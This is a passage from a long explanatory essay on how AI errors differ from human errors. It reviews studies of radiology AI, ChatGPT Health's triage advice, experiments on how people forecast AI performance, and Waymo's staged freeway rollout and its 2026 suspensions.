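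Plesner thinks the AI's misses were more severe because radiologists consider the patient's condition when they interpret an image and the AI does not. The study did not test this, and the way radiologists write reports may also contribute. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes software that compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their reports and found discrepancies in 5,289. An outside radiologist judged that only 47 of these were relevant findings that the report had left out. In some of the others, the report had used a brief phrase such as "known extensive disease". If the Danish radiologists sometimes left out trivial findings on purpose, some of their 158 "misses" were not mistakes, and counting them would make the radiologists' misses look milder on average than the AI's.

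The AI did much better with a more cautious cut-off. When it caught at least 98% of the remarkable X-rays, it had fewer critical misses than the reports and could still clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable ones, depending on the setting. This comes close to a safe operating region for part of a radiologist's work. But the AI's own score sets the boundary of that region, so the researchers could draw it without knowing which X-rays radiologists found easy.

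### ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the general public, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without test results and examination findings. They gave the system each of these 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether somebody had played down or exaggerated the problem, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Three doctors set the correct answers. Half of the versions had a single correct answer, and the error rates for these were as follows.

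| Correct advice | Versions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 64.8% (83 of 128) |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 51.6% (33 of 64) |

The system was too cautious with the least urgent cases. It mostly told people who could have stayed at home that they should book an appointment, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. In the most urgent cases, every error delayed care, because the system told patients with an emergency to see a doctor within a day or two.

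Those emergencies involved only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a shortage of insulin turns the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one reply, the system mentioned the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but then wrote that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". It made no such errors in 128 answers on four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta). The system therefore handled the emergencies that are most obvious to people reliably, but made errors when the emergency depended on how the illness was developing.

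Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases the AI got wrong. If so, the AI failed at tasks that are easy for humans, but the researchers did not test any clinicians on the scenarios. Triage may be harder for people than it looks. According to *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave children the same urgency rating as a physician only 53.1% of the time. ChatGPT 4o matched the physician 76.1% of the time, and Grok 3 did so 47.0% of the time.

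OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect normal use. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which it can ask follow-up questions, not for answering on the basis of one message.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a related objection, that the original prompt required one of four letters as an answer and told the system not to ask questions. They gave the basic version of each of the 60 cases to six leading models in several formats. On the four that were emergencies, the models gave advice that was not urgent enough 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When they used the same rewritten cases but required a one-letter answer, it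 was 21%.

The scorers classified all the free-text answers counted as errors as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the advice was usually more urgent. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. The scorers recorded only the main recommendation. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed with the official answer for asthma, and thought that telling the patient to see a doctor soon could be appropriate.

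This makes the 51.6% figure a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health endangers people with emergencies, but it does not show that the system is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and because each format produced new answers, they cannot tell how much of the difference came from changes in the advice and how much from the scoring alone. They have also withdrawn a claim from an earlier version of their paper that letting patients write naturally restores the models' performance. The dispute over asthma does not affect the 64.8% error rate for people who could have stayed at home.

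Later models still give some advice that is not urgent enough. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers 150 answers from each of three models to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4.7% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. The models were again less reliable in high-risk cases, where the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. The questions were different, so these figures do not measure progress since January.

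### Why the errors differ

Some cases are hard for both people and AI systems. A hairline crack, for example, gives either one little visual evidence. Kang and colleagues found that many of their difficult scans showed bleeding beside normal structures that resemble it. Such cases probably explain much of the agreement between clinicians and AI. But a person can miss a faint mark by not looking closely enough, whereas software processes the whole image every time, which may be why the AI detected the two faint cancers.

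An AI system may also rely on image features that clinicians ignore, because it learns whatever separates sick from healthy patients in its training images, which can include things unrelated to the disease. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed that systems trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on markings at the edges of the images and did worse on images from new hospitals. Radiologists find X-rays from another hospital no harder to read. There is no direct evidence that relying on unrelated features caused any of the errors described above. In the mammogram that scored 0.087, a map of the regions that most influenced the AI overlapped the cancer, so the system seems to have responded to the right place but still given it a low score.

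A good average can also hide a group of patients for whom the system works badly. Suppose a system is right for 75% of patients with a rare disease and 95% of everyone else. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, its overall accuracy is still 94.8%. The fracture detector in the brittle-bone study had no specific training on fragile bones. In an earlier study of 478 children, it had a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 84.6%. Among the children with brittle bones, its sensitivity was 86% and its specificity 57%. Pauling and colleagues had no comparison group, so differences between the studies may explain part of the drop.

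The manufacturer says the detector is suitable for adults and children, with no minimum age. An operational envelope defined by age would therefore include children with brittle bones. Doctors who rarely see the disease also miss new fractures on these X-rays. The radiologists in the study specialised in children, and a hospital without such specialists might not notice what the detector had missed.

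Missing context is the explanation with the most experimental support. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that adding test results and examination findings raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy improved mostly for people who did not need a doctor. For example, the system usually told a 24-year-old with a sore throat to see a doctor within 48 hours, but always advised staying at home when the message included a negative strep test. A clinician could have done the test. The extra information did not help in emergencies, where the error rate was 56.2% with it and 46.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

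Extra information can also mislead the system. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it displayed a link to a crisis line in all 16 trials without blood test results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. A clinician would know without having to think that normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that training data contain too few cases at the extremes of urgency, and a reviewer made a similar point in the journal's *Peer Review File*. This cannot be the whole explanation, because strokes and torn aortas are also extreme and the system recognised them every time. The training data may contain many textbook emergencies but few that are still developing, though nobody has checked.

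In practice, patients supply the context, and they may not know what to mention. Ranji notes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the accuracy of language models fell sharply in a trial by Bean and colleagues when members of the public supplied the details. Whoever writes up a case has already done part of the clinician's job by picking out the symptoms that matter. A model that does well on written cases may therefore do badly when a patient describes the same illness.

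## How people predict what an AI system can do

The mismatches in language, driving and medicine would do little harm if people expected them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and hopeless at conversation, yet people rely on them without hesitation because they know what to expect. The argument about deployment therefore depends on its second premise, that people assume the tasks humans find easy or hard are also easy or hard for AI systems.

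### Ability and difficulty

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) start from a model of how people judge one another. Each person has a single level of ability in a subject, and each problem has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. They also assume that solving a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one, and that failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. The formula that Tan and colleagues used for children's answers has all these properties.

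Suppose a teacher meets a new pupil who is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics, with these invented chances of success.

| | Strong pupil | Weak pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 98% | 80% |
| Hard problem | 70% | 20% |

Before seeing any work, the teacher should give the pupil a 45% chance of solving a hard problem, the average of 70% and 20%. Then the pupil fails an easy problem. Strong pupils do this 2% of the time and weak pupils 20%, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the pupil is strong falls from 0.5 to

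0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.09

The pupil's chance of solving a hard problem is now 0.09 × 70% + 0.91 × 20% ≈ 25%. If the pupil had failed a hard problem instead, the probability that they are strong would have fallen only to 0.27, and their chance of solving another hard problem would be 34%.

Unlike the pupil, an AI system might make errors that are unrelated to how hard people find a problem. If a strong system of this kind solves 70% of all problems and a weak one solves 20%, any failure should lower the forecast from 45% to 34%, whether the problem was easy or hard. Someone who used the teacher's table would lower the forecast to 25% after a failure on an easy problem and might give up on the system too soon.

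The table causes a bigger mistake after a success. When the system solves a hard problem, the probability that it is strong rises to 0.78. Its chance of solving an easy problem is then 94% according to the teacher's table, but the correct figure is 59%.

People may also project only in part. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, the difficulty that a person attributes to a problem for the AI is

λ × (human difficulty) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

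where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the person uses the teacher's table unchanged, and at λ = 0 the person judges the AI correctly. They derive this formula by supposing that people take human difficulty as their first guess and correct it with whatever unreliable evidence they have about the AI. The less reliable the evidence, the larger λ should be. Projection can therefore be a sensible response to ignorance, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not commit themselves to calling it a bias.

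### School mathematics

To test the model, they collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science. Adults recruited online attempted the problems, and each problem's human difficulty was measured as the share of them who got it wrong. The adults averaged 67% correct. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82%, but its errors were unrelated to human difficulty. People's success rate fell from about 95% on the easiest tenth of the problems to 21% on the hardest, while ChatGPT failed around a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

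In the main experiment, 911 people forecast ChatGPT's performance and 222 forecast a randomly chosen person's. Each participant solved ten problems and stated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had answered each one correctly. Accurate forecasts earned a small bonus. The researchers never mentioned difficulty, and neither group knew about the other.

Participants' forecasts of success for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, while their forecasts for a person fell from 85% to 30%. They expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. The claim about deployment depends on this tendency to trust AI with tasks that look easy.

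Forecasts for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply with difficulty as forecasts for other people. This might mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto AI, or that they think machines are good at mathematics. To check the second explanation, Dreyfuss and Raux picked out the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Those participants' forecasts for other people fell with difficulty at almost the same rate as the forecasts for ChatGPT, so many participants may have thought of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics.

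Next, participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one other problem, and revised their forecast for a hard one. As the model predicts, a success raised the forecast more if the problem they saw was hard, and a failure lowered it more if that problem was easy. The effects were moderate. By the study's estimates, a success on a problem that 80% of people miss raised the forecast by about 11 points more than a success on one that 10% miss, and a failure on the harder problem lowered it by about 5 points less.

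People's forecasts of how other people would perform accounted for 39% of the variation in actual results, while their forecasts for ChatGPT accounted for 0.2%. Part of this gap arises because the researchers compared forecasts about people with an average over dozens of answers, which is fairly predictable, but compared forecasts about ChatGPT with a single right or wrong answer.

The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on the system. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same problems to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. For every ten points of human difficulty, participants' forecasts for ChatGPT fell by about 3 points. Bard's accuracy also fell by about 3 points, so the same forecasts would have had the right slope for Bard but would have been too high throughout. GPT-4 solved about 98% of the easiest problems, and its accuracy fell by only about 1 point for every ten points of difficulty. For GPT-4,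 a forecast of 90% on the easiest problems would have been too low, and a forecast of 65% on the hardest would have been far too low.

The experiment is good evidence that people predict how well AI will do a task from how hard the task is for humans. It is weaker evidence that this makes them trust AI too much on easy tasks, since that happened with ChatGPT 3.5 but would not have happened with GPT-4.

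### All or nothing

Wrong forecasts would matter less if people corrected them after using the system, but Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI (λ = 1) will not settle on using it for only part of the work, even when partial use is best.

Suppose a manager has two kinds of problem, one easy for people and one hard, and can give each kind to people or to an AI system. The manager knows how good the people are but must infer the AI's ability from its results. A decision is stable if it is the best one given the manager's beliefs, and those beliefs are the best available explanation of the results the decision produces. Economists call this a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

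Suppose the manager uses the AI only for hard problems and infers its ability from its success rate on them. If that ability is higher than people's, the model implies that the AI will also beat people on easy problems, so the manager hands those over too. If it is lower, the manager gives the hard problems back to people. Partial use is unstable in both cases. The same reasoning applies to a manager who uses the AI only for easy problems.

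Not using the AI at all is always stable, because a manager who expects it to do badly never sees a result that contradicts the expectation. Full use is stable when the AI's combined results on easy and hard problems imply that it is more able than people. Under the formula from the children's tests, the manager can check this by adding the two success rates for each and comparing the totals. Suppose people solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI solves 66% of each. The AI's total is 132 and the people's is 101, so the manager concludes that the AI is more able and gives it all the problems.

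If the two kinds of problem are equally common, using the AI for everything gets 66% right overall. Leaving the easy problems to people would raise this to 72%, and leaving everything to people would lower it to about 51%. Compared with the best arrangement, a manager loses six points by using the AI for everything and more than twenty by never using it.

The proof assumes that the manager holds on to the idea of a single ability despite evidence against it. Under full use, the AI solves 66% of the easy problems, fewer than people would, and the manager explains this result away. Experiments would have to test whether real people are this stubborn.

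Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment with the success rates just given. For each of 60 problems, 30 of each kind, participants chose either a person or the AI to solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end they chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. For some participants the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and example answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the others it was a "black box", which the instructions described in impersonal language. The researchers expected people to project less onto the black box.

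Of the 59 participants in the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for every problem, compared with 15% of the 58 in the black-box group. The best choice was to use the AI only for the hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did. Most people in both groups therefore settled on partial use, which the theorem rules out for somebody who projects fully, so at most about a third of the Morgan group behaved like the stubborn manager.

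Even that number may be too high, because people can choose full use without projecting. By the end of the 60 rounds, participants who dealt with Morgan estimated its success rate on easy problems at 71% on average, and the people's at 72%. These estimates were too high for the AI and too low for the people. Anyone who believed them would have thought the choice hardly mattered.

Besides reducing projection, the change of presentation lowered participants' expectations of the AI from the start, though the difference in full use remained after the researchers controlled for this. An earlier sample of 309 people had also shown less full use with the black box, but no increase in the best choice. Many of those participants seem not to have realised which set of problems was harder for people, so the researchers labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The finding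 that a plainer presentation leads to better decisions rests only on the second sample of 117 people and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

People might project features other than difficulty onto AI. Dreyfuss and Raux's field test used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a parent's question to the closest one in a set of prepared questions and shows that question's answer, which a person has checked. When Dewey fails, it therefore gives a sound answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install the seat, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

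The researchers searched real conversations for pairs like this. In each pair, users had asked the same thing, and parents rated the two answers as equally useless but one misunderstanding as more reasonable. The researchers then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. In the useless answers, half of the participants saw reasonable misunderstandings and half saw strange ones.

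Strange misunderstandings by the chatbot Dewey reduced participants' estimates of its accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. Participants were then offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable errors and 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the reasonable-error group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the strange-error group (about 6) used it. These numbers are too small to show much about the size of the effect on behaviour.

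The two groups saw equally useless answers, so a general dislike of machines that make mistakes cannot explain why the groups differed. That dislike does exist, though. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 experiment in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The paper treats overestimating and underestimating AI as separate problems.

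Parents rated most of Dewey's answers as useful, so the participants who turned away from it were probably too harsh. An organisation that reacted as they did would drop a useful system after a few odd mistakes. That would be a loss, but the argument about deployment concerns the opposite mistake, which is using a system that isn't good enough.

### When people choose the questions

In the school mathematics experiment, participants who saw ChatGPT solve one problem always predicted how it would do on another in the same subject. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covers a wider range of subjects. It studies the human generalization function, the rule people use to revise their belief about how an AI system will answer one question after seeing it answer another.

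Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on 79 kinds of task, including law, chemistry, literature and logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate of whether it would get the other right. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, does little for people's confidence in a model's arithmetic. People seem to think a model has several separate abilities, so the all-or-nothing result should apply only to work that people regard as a single subject. To avoid collecting thousands of unchanged estimates, the researchers used software to select pairs that were more likely to change them.

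When people did change their estimates, the changes followed a pattern. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict them from the text of the two questions. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, it correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the AI system's earlier answer was correct achieved 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

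The predictions also fit Dreyfuss and Raux's model. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour did not change people's confidence in an LLM's ability to answer chemistry questions, but a wrong answer to it probably reduced that confidence. One participant who changed their mind explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Vafa and colleagues warn that such interpretations of single examples do not hold in every case.

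They then show that a stronger model can give more wrong answers than a weaker one when people use these beliefs to decide what to ask. Suppose two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The stronger model is at least as good on every question. But a user who tries the weaker model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. A user who sees the stronger model do arithmetic and multivariable calculus may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, it gets a third of them wrong.

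Ranking models on a fixed set of questions does not guarantee that they will rank the same way once people choose what to ask each one. The order can reverse for any two models, even if the better one correctly answers everything the worse one does, as long as the better one gets some question wrong and the worse one gets some question right. If people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the worse model only a question it gets right, the better model scores 0% and the worse one 100%.

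This proof shows what is possible with worst-case questions. It does not show that people choose badly in practice. Accuracy on the chosen questions is also only one way to measure how well a user does. With 100 questions of each kind, the user of the weaker model gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the user of the stronger model gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second user's misplaced confidence does net harm only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

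Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing the models' answers with the beliefs people would be expected to hold after seeing one earlier answer. GPT-4 matched those beliefs best for a user willing to rely on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right. It came last, behind several much smaller models, for a user who required 99%, a threshold that makes wrong answers count far more than right ones.

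The order of the models at the 99% threshold is weak evidence, however, because all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392. At that threshold, the score is close to one minus the average confidence people would have in the model's wrong answers. This confidence was therefore roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, a much smaller model. BERT estimated these beliefs from the judgements of people who did not know which model they were judging. The low scores are more informative than the order, because they imply that people would, on average, have thought each model's wrong answers were probably right.

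### Errors on simple diagrams

If people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks that humans do, a system that fails at easy tasks should deter them more than one that fails at hard tasks. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. A simple diagram was a row of three boxes, and a complex one had more boxes and a branch.

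Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed at one, three or five of them, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The rules made it best to bid what using the tool was worth to them, so a bid of 25 cents implied that the bidder thought it had roughly an even chance of success.

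More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.161).

Given the margin of error, a small effect remains possible, but one as large as the six-cent difference between one error and five is unlikely. People's stated expectations of AI fell more after easy errors than after hard ones. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, but Anthis and colleagues found this difference only by searching through subgroups, so it needs to be replicated.

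This is the most direct challenge to the idea that projection governs what people do, but a difference between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants one result and asked about another problem, so participants had to make assumptions. Anthis and colleagues showed ten results, ordered by complexity, and then a summary, so attentive participants could see where the tool failed and had little need to assume anything.

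The average bid may also hide a change in which diagrams people trusted the tool with. A participant who had seen it fail on simple diagrams might have bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, which would be a sensible response to a tool with uneven abilities. Another might have lowered every bid slightly. Both could produce the same average, and the published results do not separate bids by diagram difficulty.

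The gap between stated expectations and bids is a reason to be cautious about surveys. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports a similar gap between how people expected to use AI and how they used it. Almost nobody expected to use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when the tool was available. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. People used AI significantly more than they had predicted on eight of twelve easy tasks, while their forecasts were off for only three of twelve difficult ones. An organisation that asked its staff which tasks they would hand to AI might therefore miss many of the easy ones.

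### Practice, skill and newer models

Practice weakened projection in the experiment with Morgan. At the start, participants expected Morgan to solve 89% of the easy problems and 79% of the hard ones. After 60 rounds, they expected 71% and 70%, close to the true figure of 66%. Their final choices did not fully reflect this change in their beliefs.

The participants learned under ideal conditions, because the researchers told them after every problem whether the answer was right. At work, people often have to judge that for themselves, and Zhou and colleagues found that they accept many wrong answers as correct. The AI in the experiment also failed a third of the time, which gave participants many failures to learn from. If a system fails 2% of easy tasks, someone who tries 30 of them has a 55% chance of seeing no failures (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). As systems improve, projection therefore does less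 harm per task but becomes harder to unlearn.

Being good at a task may not help people much in predicting how a machine will do at it. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) had 119 students in Zurich practise a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. The students then watched the first half to three quarters of recorded landings by an AI system and by a human player, and guessed how each would end. The researchers had selected recordings in which the two succeeded equally often. People usually steadied the ship above the target and came down, while the AI tended to land outside the flags and slide across the ground to the middle.

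The students correctly predicted the outcome of 67% of the human landing attempts and 58% of the AI's. Guessing "success" every time would have been slightly more accurate for the AI, at 60%. The students did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. Knowing which player they were watching made no difference, so the AI's unfamiliar flying style probably caused the gap. Students who were better at the game were more confident that they could predict both players, but they were no more accurate. However, Kandul and colleagues did not test real experts. The students landed only about one attempt in ten, and most never landed.

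The best-known study of skilled professionals is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), which gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 would get wrong, and consultants who used it there were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Dreyfuss and Raux cite this result as an example of the harm from misjudging whether a task is beyond an AI's abilities.

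Professional training did not protect the consultants, but the study compared their results, not their forecasts, so it does not show why they relied on GPT-4. They may have been projecting, reasoning that a model that had done harder work could do this task too. They may equally have read a fluent, plausible answer and believed it.

It is harder to say whether newer models have changed how people predict, but what is difficult for people still differs from what is difficult for AI. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models averaged 100% on addition but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid, although economists who use both tasks in experiments have traditionally considered addition more demanding. People who assume that the same tasks are difficult for AI as for humans would still make wrong predictions on tasks like these.

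The public, however, has changed since Dreyfuss and Raux collected their forecasts in late 2023, when only about a quarter of participants had ever used an AI system. People with years of practice may have learned some of the common weaknesses of these systems. The weak effect that Anthis and colleagues found in 2026, strongest among people who pay little attention to AI, is consistent with this, but their task was so different that the comparison proves little. Nobody seems to have repeated the mathematics experiment with current users and a current model.

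Apart from the consultants, the participants were lay people (online volunteers, students and parents), who mostly played for small sums. None of them was deciding where an organisation should use a system, and someone who projects human difficulty onto AI in a quick forecast may not do so when they have measured failure rates. The experiments are therefore better evidence of a decision-maker's initial guess than of the final decision.

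## Deciding where a system may operate and in what order to expand

The volunteers who forecast ChatGPT's answers had a few cents at stake and at most one earlier answer to go on. A company deciding where its cars may drive has engineers, test results and lawyers, so its plans may depend little on anyone's sense of what is easy. The third premise of the argument, which concerns such plans, is true only if organisations choose the first stages of deployment and set limits on where a system may operate by predicting its performance from how hard the work is for people.

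### What success at one stage is worth

A company that releases a system in stages wants to limit the harm from early mistakes and learn whether the system is ready for wider use. Both aims depend on the order of the stages. If the failure rate rises with each stage, the early stages do the least harm, and a system that fails too often in one stage should not move to the next, where it would do at least as badly. If the order is wrong, the system may do most of its damage at the start, and its early record is a poor guide to how it will perform later.

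Even when a company expands in the right order, success at one stage is only limited evidence that the next will go well. A failure rate of one in 100,000 at the first stage could be followed by a rate of one in 90,000 at the second, or one in ten. The company needs further reason to think the rate will not jump.

A company can use a driving system's record on streets to judge how it will do on freeways if the same qualities make a system good at both. In a hypothetical case, half of all driving systems are good, failing on one street trip in 10,000, and half are poor, failing on one in 100. A poor system would complete 500 street trips without a failure less than 1% of the time, so after such a run the probability that the system is good rises from 50% to over 99%. If systems that do well on streets also do well on freeways, the run gives the company strong evidence about freeways before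 it drives on one. The probability that the system is good on freeways is still 50% if performance there is unrelated to performance on streets.

The number of successful trials matters too. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is the 3/*p* rule rearranged, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. For example, a robotaxi company might complete a million trips without a failure in a city where it rains on 1% of trips and never snows.

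| Condition | Trips without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All trips | 1,000,000 | 3 per million |
| Rain | 10,000 | 300 per million |
| Snow | 0 | None |

If the company moves to a city where it rains on 30% of trips, failures in rain alone could reach 0.3 × 300 = 90 per million trips, thirty times the original bound. The million trips give no upper bound on the failure rate in snow.

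Severe crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes a very large number of miles. An operator needs about 324 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its automated fleet's death rate is no higher than that of California's human drivers, which is one per 108 million miles. If one death occurs, it needs about 512 million miles, because the upper bound on the rate after one death in *n* miles is 4.74/*n*. At two million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in the autumn of 2025, driving even 324 million miles takes about three years. The operator will have changed the software many times by then, and any change can introduce a new fault, as it did with the school buses.

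The number of test miles required also grows as a road gets safer for human drivers. If they had one death per 200 million miles on some type of road, a tester would need 600 million miles without a death to show that a machine matched them. The machine's safety is therefore harder to prove on roads where people rarely fail, even though those roads look like a natural first stage.

### Freeways

A driver on a freeway mostly has to stay in lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and is unlikely to meet pedestrians, cyclists or complicated junctions. Lee (2025) writes in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* that many self-driving projects, including Tesla's, experimented on freeways before surface streets because freeway driving is simpler in these ways.

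Google's project, which later became Waymo, also started on freeways. Its first tests ran between Silicon Valley and San Francisco, according to CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway*. Lee writes that by 2013 its cars could drive on freeways with an employee supervising.

At about that time, Google planned a system that would drive a car on highways and hand over to the driver in tricky situations. John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that the company had seen this as a quick way to market, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. Google dropped the plan after trials at up to 56 mph in which users napped, put on make-up and fiddled with their phones. They had failed to supervise the car, a task that sounds easier than driving it.

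Krafcik's account is some of the best evidence that perceived ease influenced a deployment plan, but it is ambiguous. Highway driving may have looked quick to bring to market because it seemed easy for a machine, because a driver would be there to handle the hard parts, or because customers would pay for it.

Waymo then did the reverse. It opened a driverless taxi service on the streets of suburban Phoenix in 2020 and kept its passengers off freeways for the next five years. This made some journeys much longer. Lee describes a 21-mile race in the Phoenix area in 2023, in which a Tesla took Interstate 10 and arrived in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo car avoided the freeway and took nearly 55.

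Waymo introduced freeway driving in steps. After a year of growing tests with a specialist in the car, it announced driverless freeway trips for employees in Phoenix (Waymo, *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing*, 2024). A year later it announced the same for employees in Los Angeles (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo is getting ready to tackle Los Angeles’ freeways*, 2025). On 12 November 2025 it began offering freeway routes to some members of the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area (Waymo, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025).

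eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025) quotes Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, who called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human driver as a backup, and at scale. An invented failure rate shows how both can be true. Say that a system makes one serious mistake per 10,000 freeway miles. A supervisor who travels 50 freeway miles a day would have to take over about once every seven months, and would think the system excellent. A thousand driverless cars, each covering 100 freeway miles a day, would make ten such mistakes daily with nobody at the wheel to correct them.

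Another reason, according to Waymo software engineer Pierre Kreitmann, is that critical events happen less often on freeways, so the company has fewer chances to see how its system handles them (quoted by CleanTechnica from TechCrunch). For example, if one kind of near-collision happened once every 1,000 miles in a city but once every 100,000 miles on a freeway, collecting a hundred examples would take 100,000 city miles or ten million freeway miles. Waymo made up part of the shortfall by staging complex merges, motorcyclists riding between lanes and vehicles breaking down at speed on closed courses and in simulations.

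### Freeway service in 2026

Waymo's public service ran for about five months before the company first restricted it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the roadworks, had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

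Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. The new version recognised roadworks better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be driving through them. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and Holt (2026) reported at the end of July that the service was returning, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

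It lasted until November, when three cars entered another closed stretch and a fourth tried to pass a police traffic break. California barred the cars from its freeways, and the same day Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo kept testing with specialists at the wheel, an earlier stage of its own plan. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In mid-November the department had set no date for a decision.

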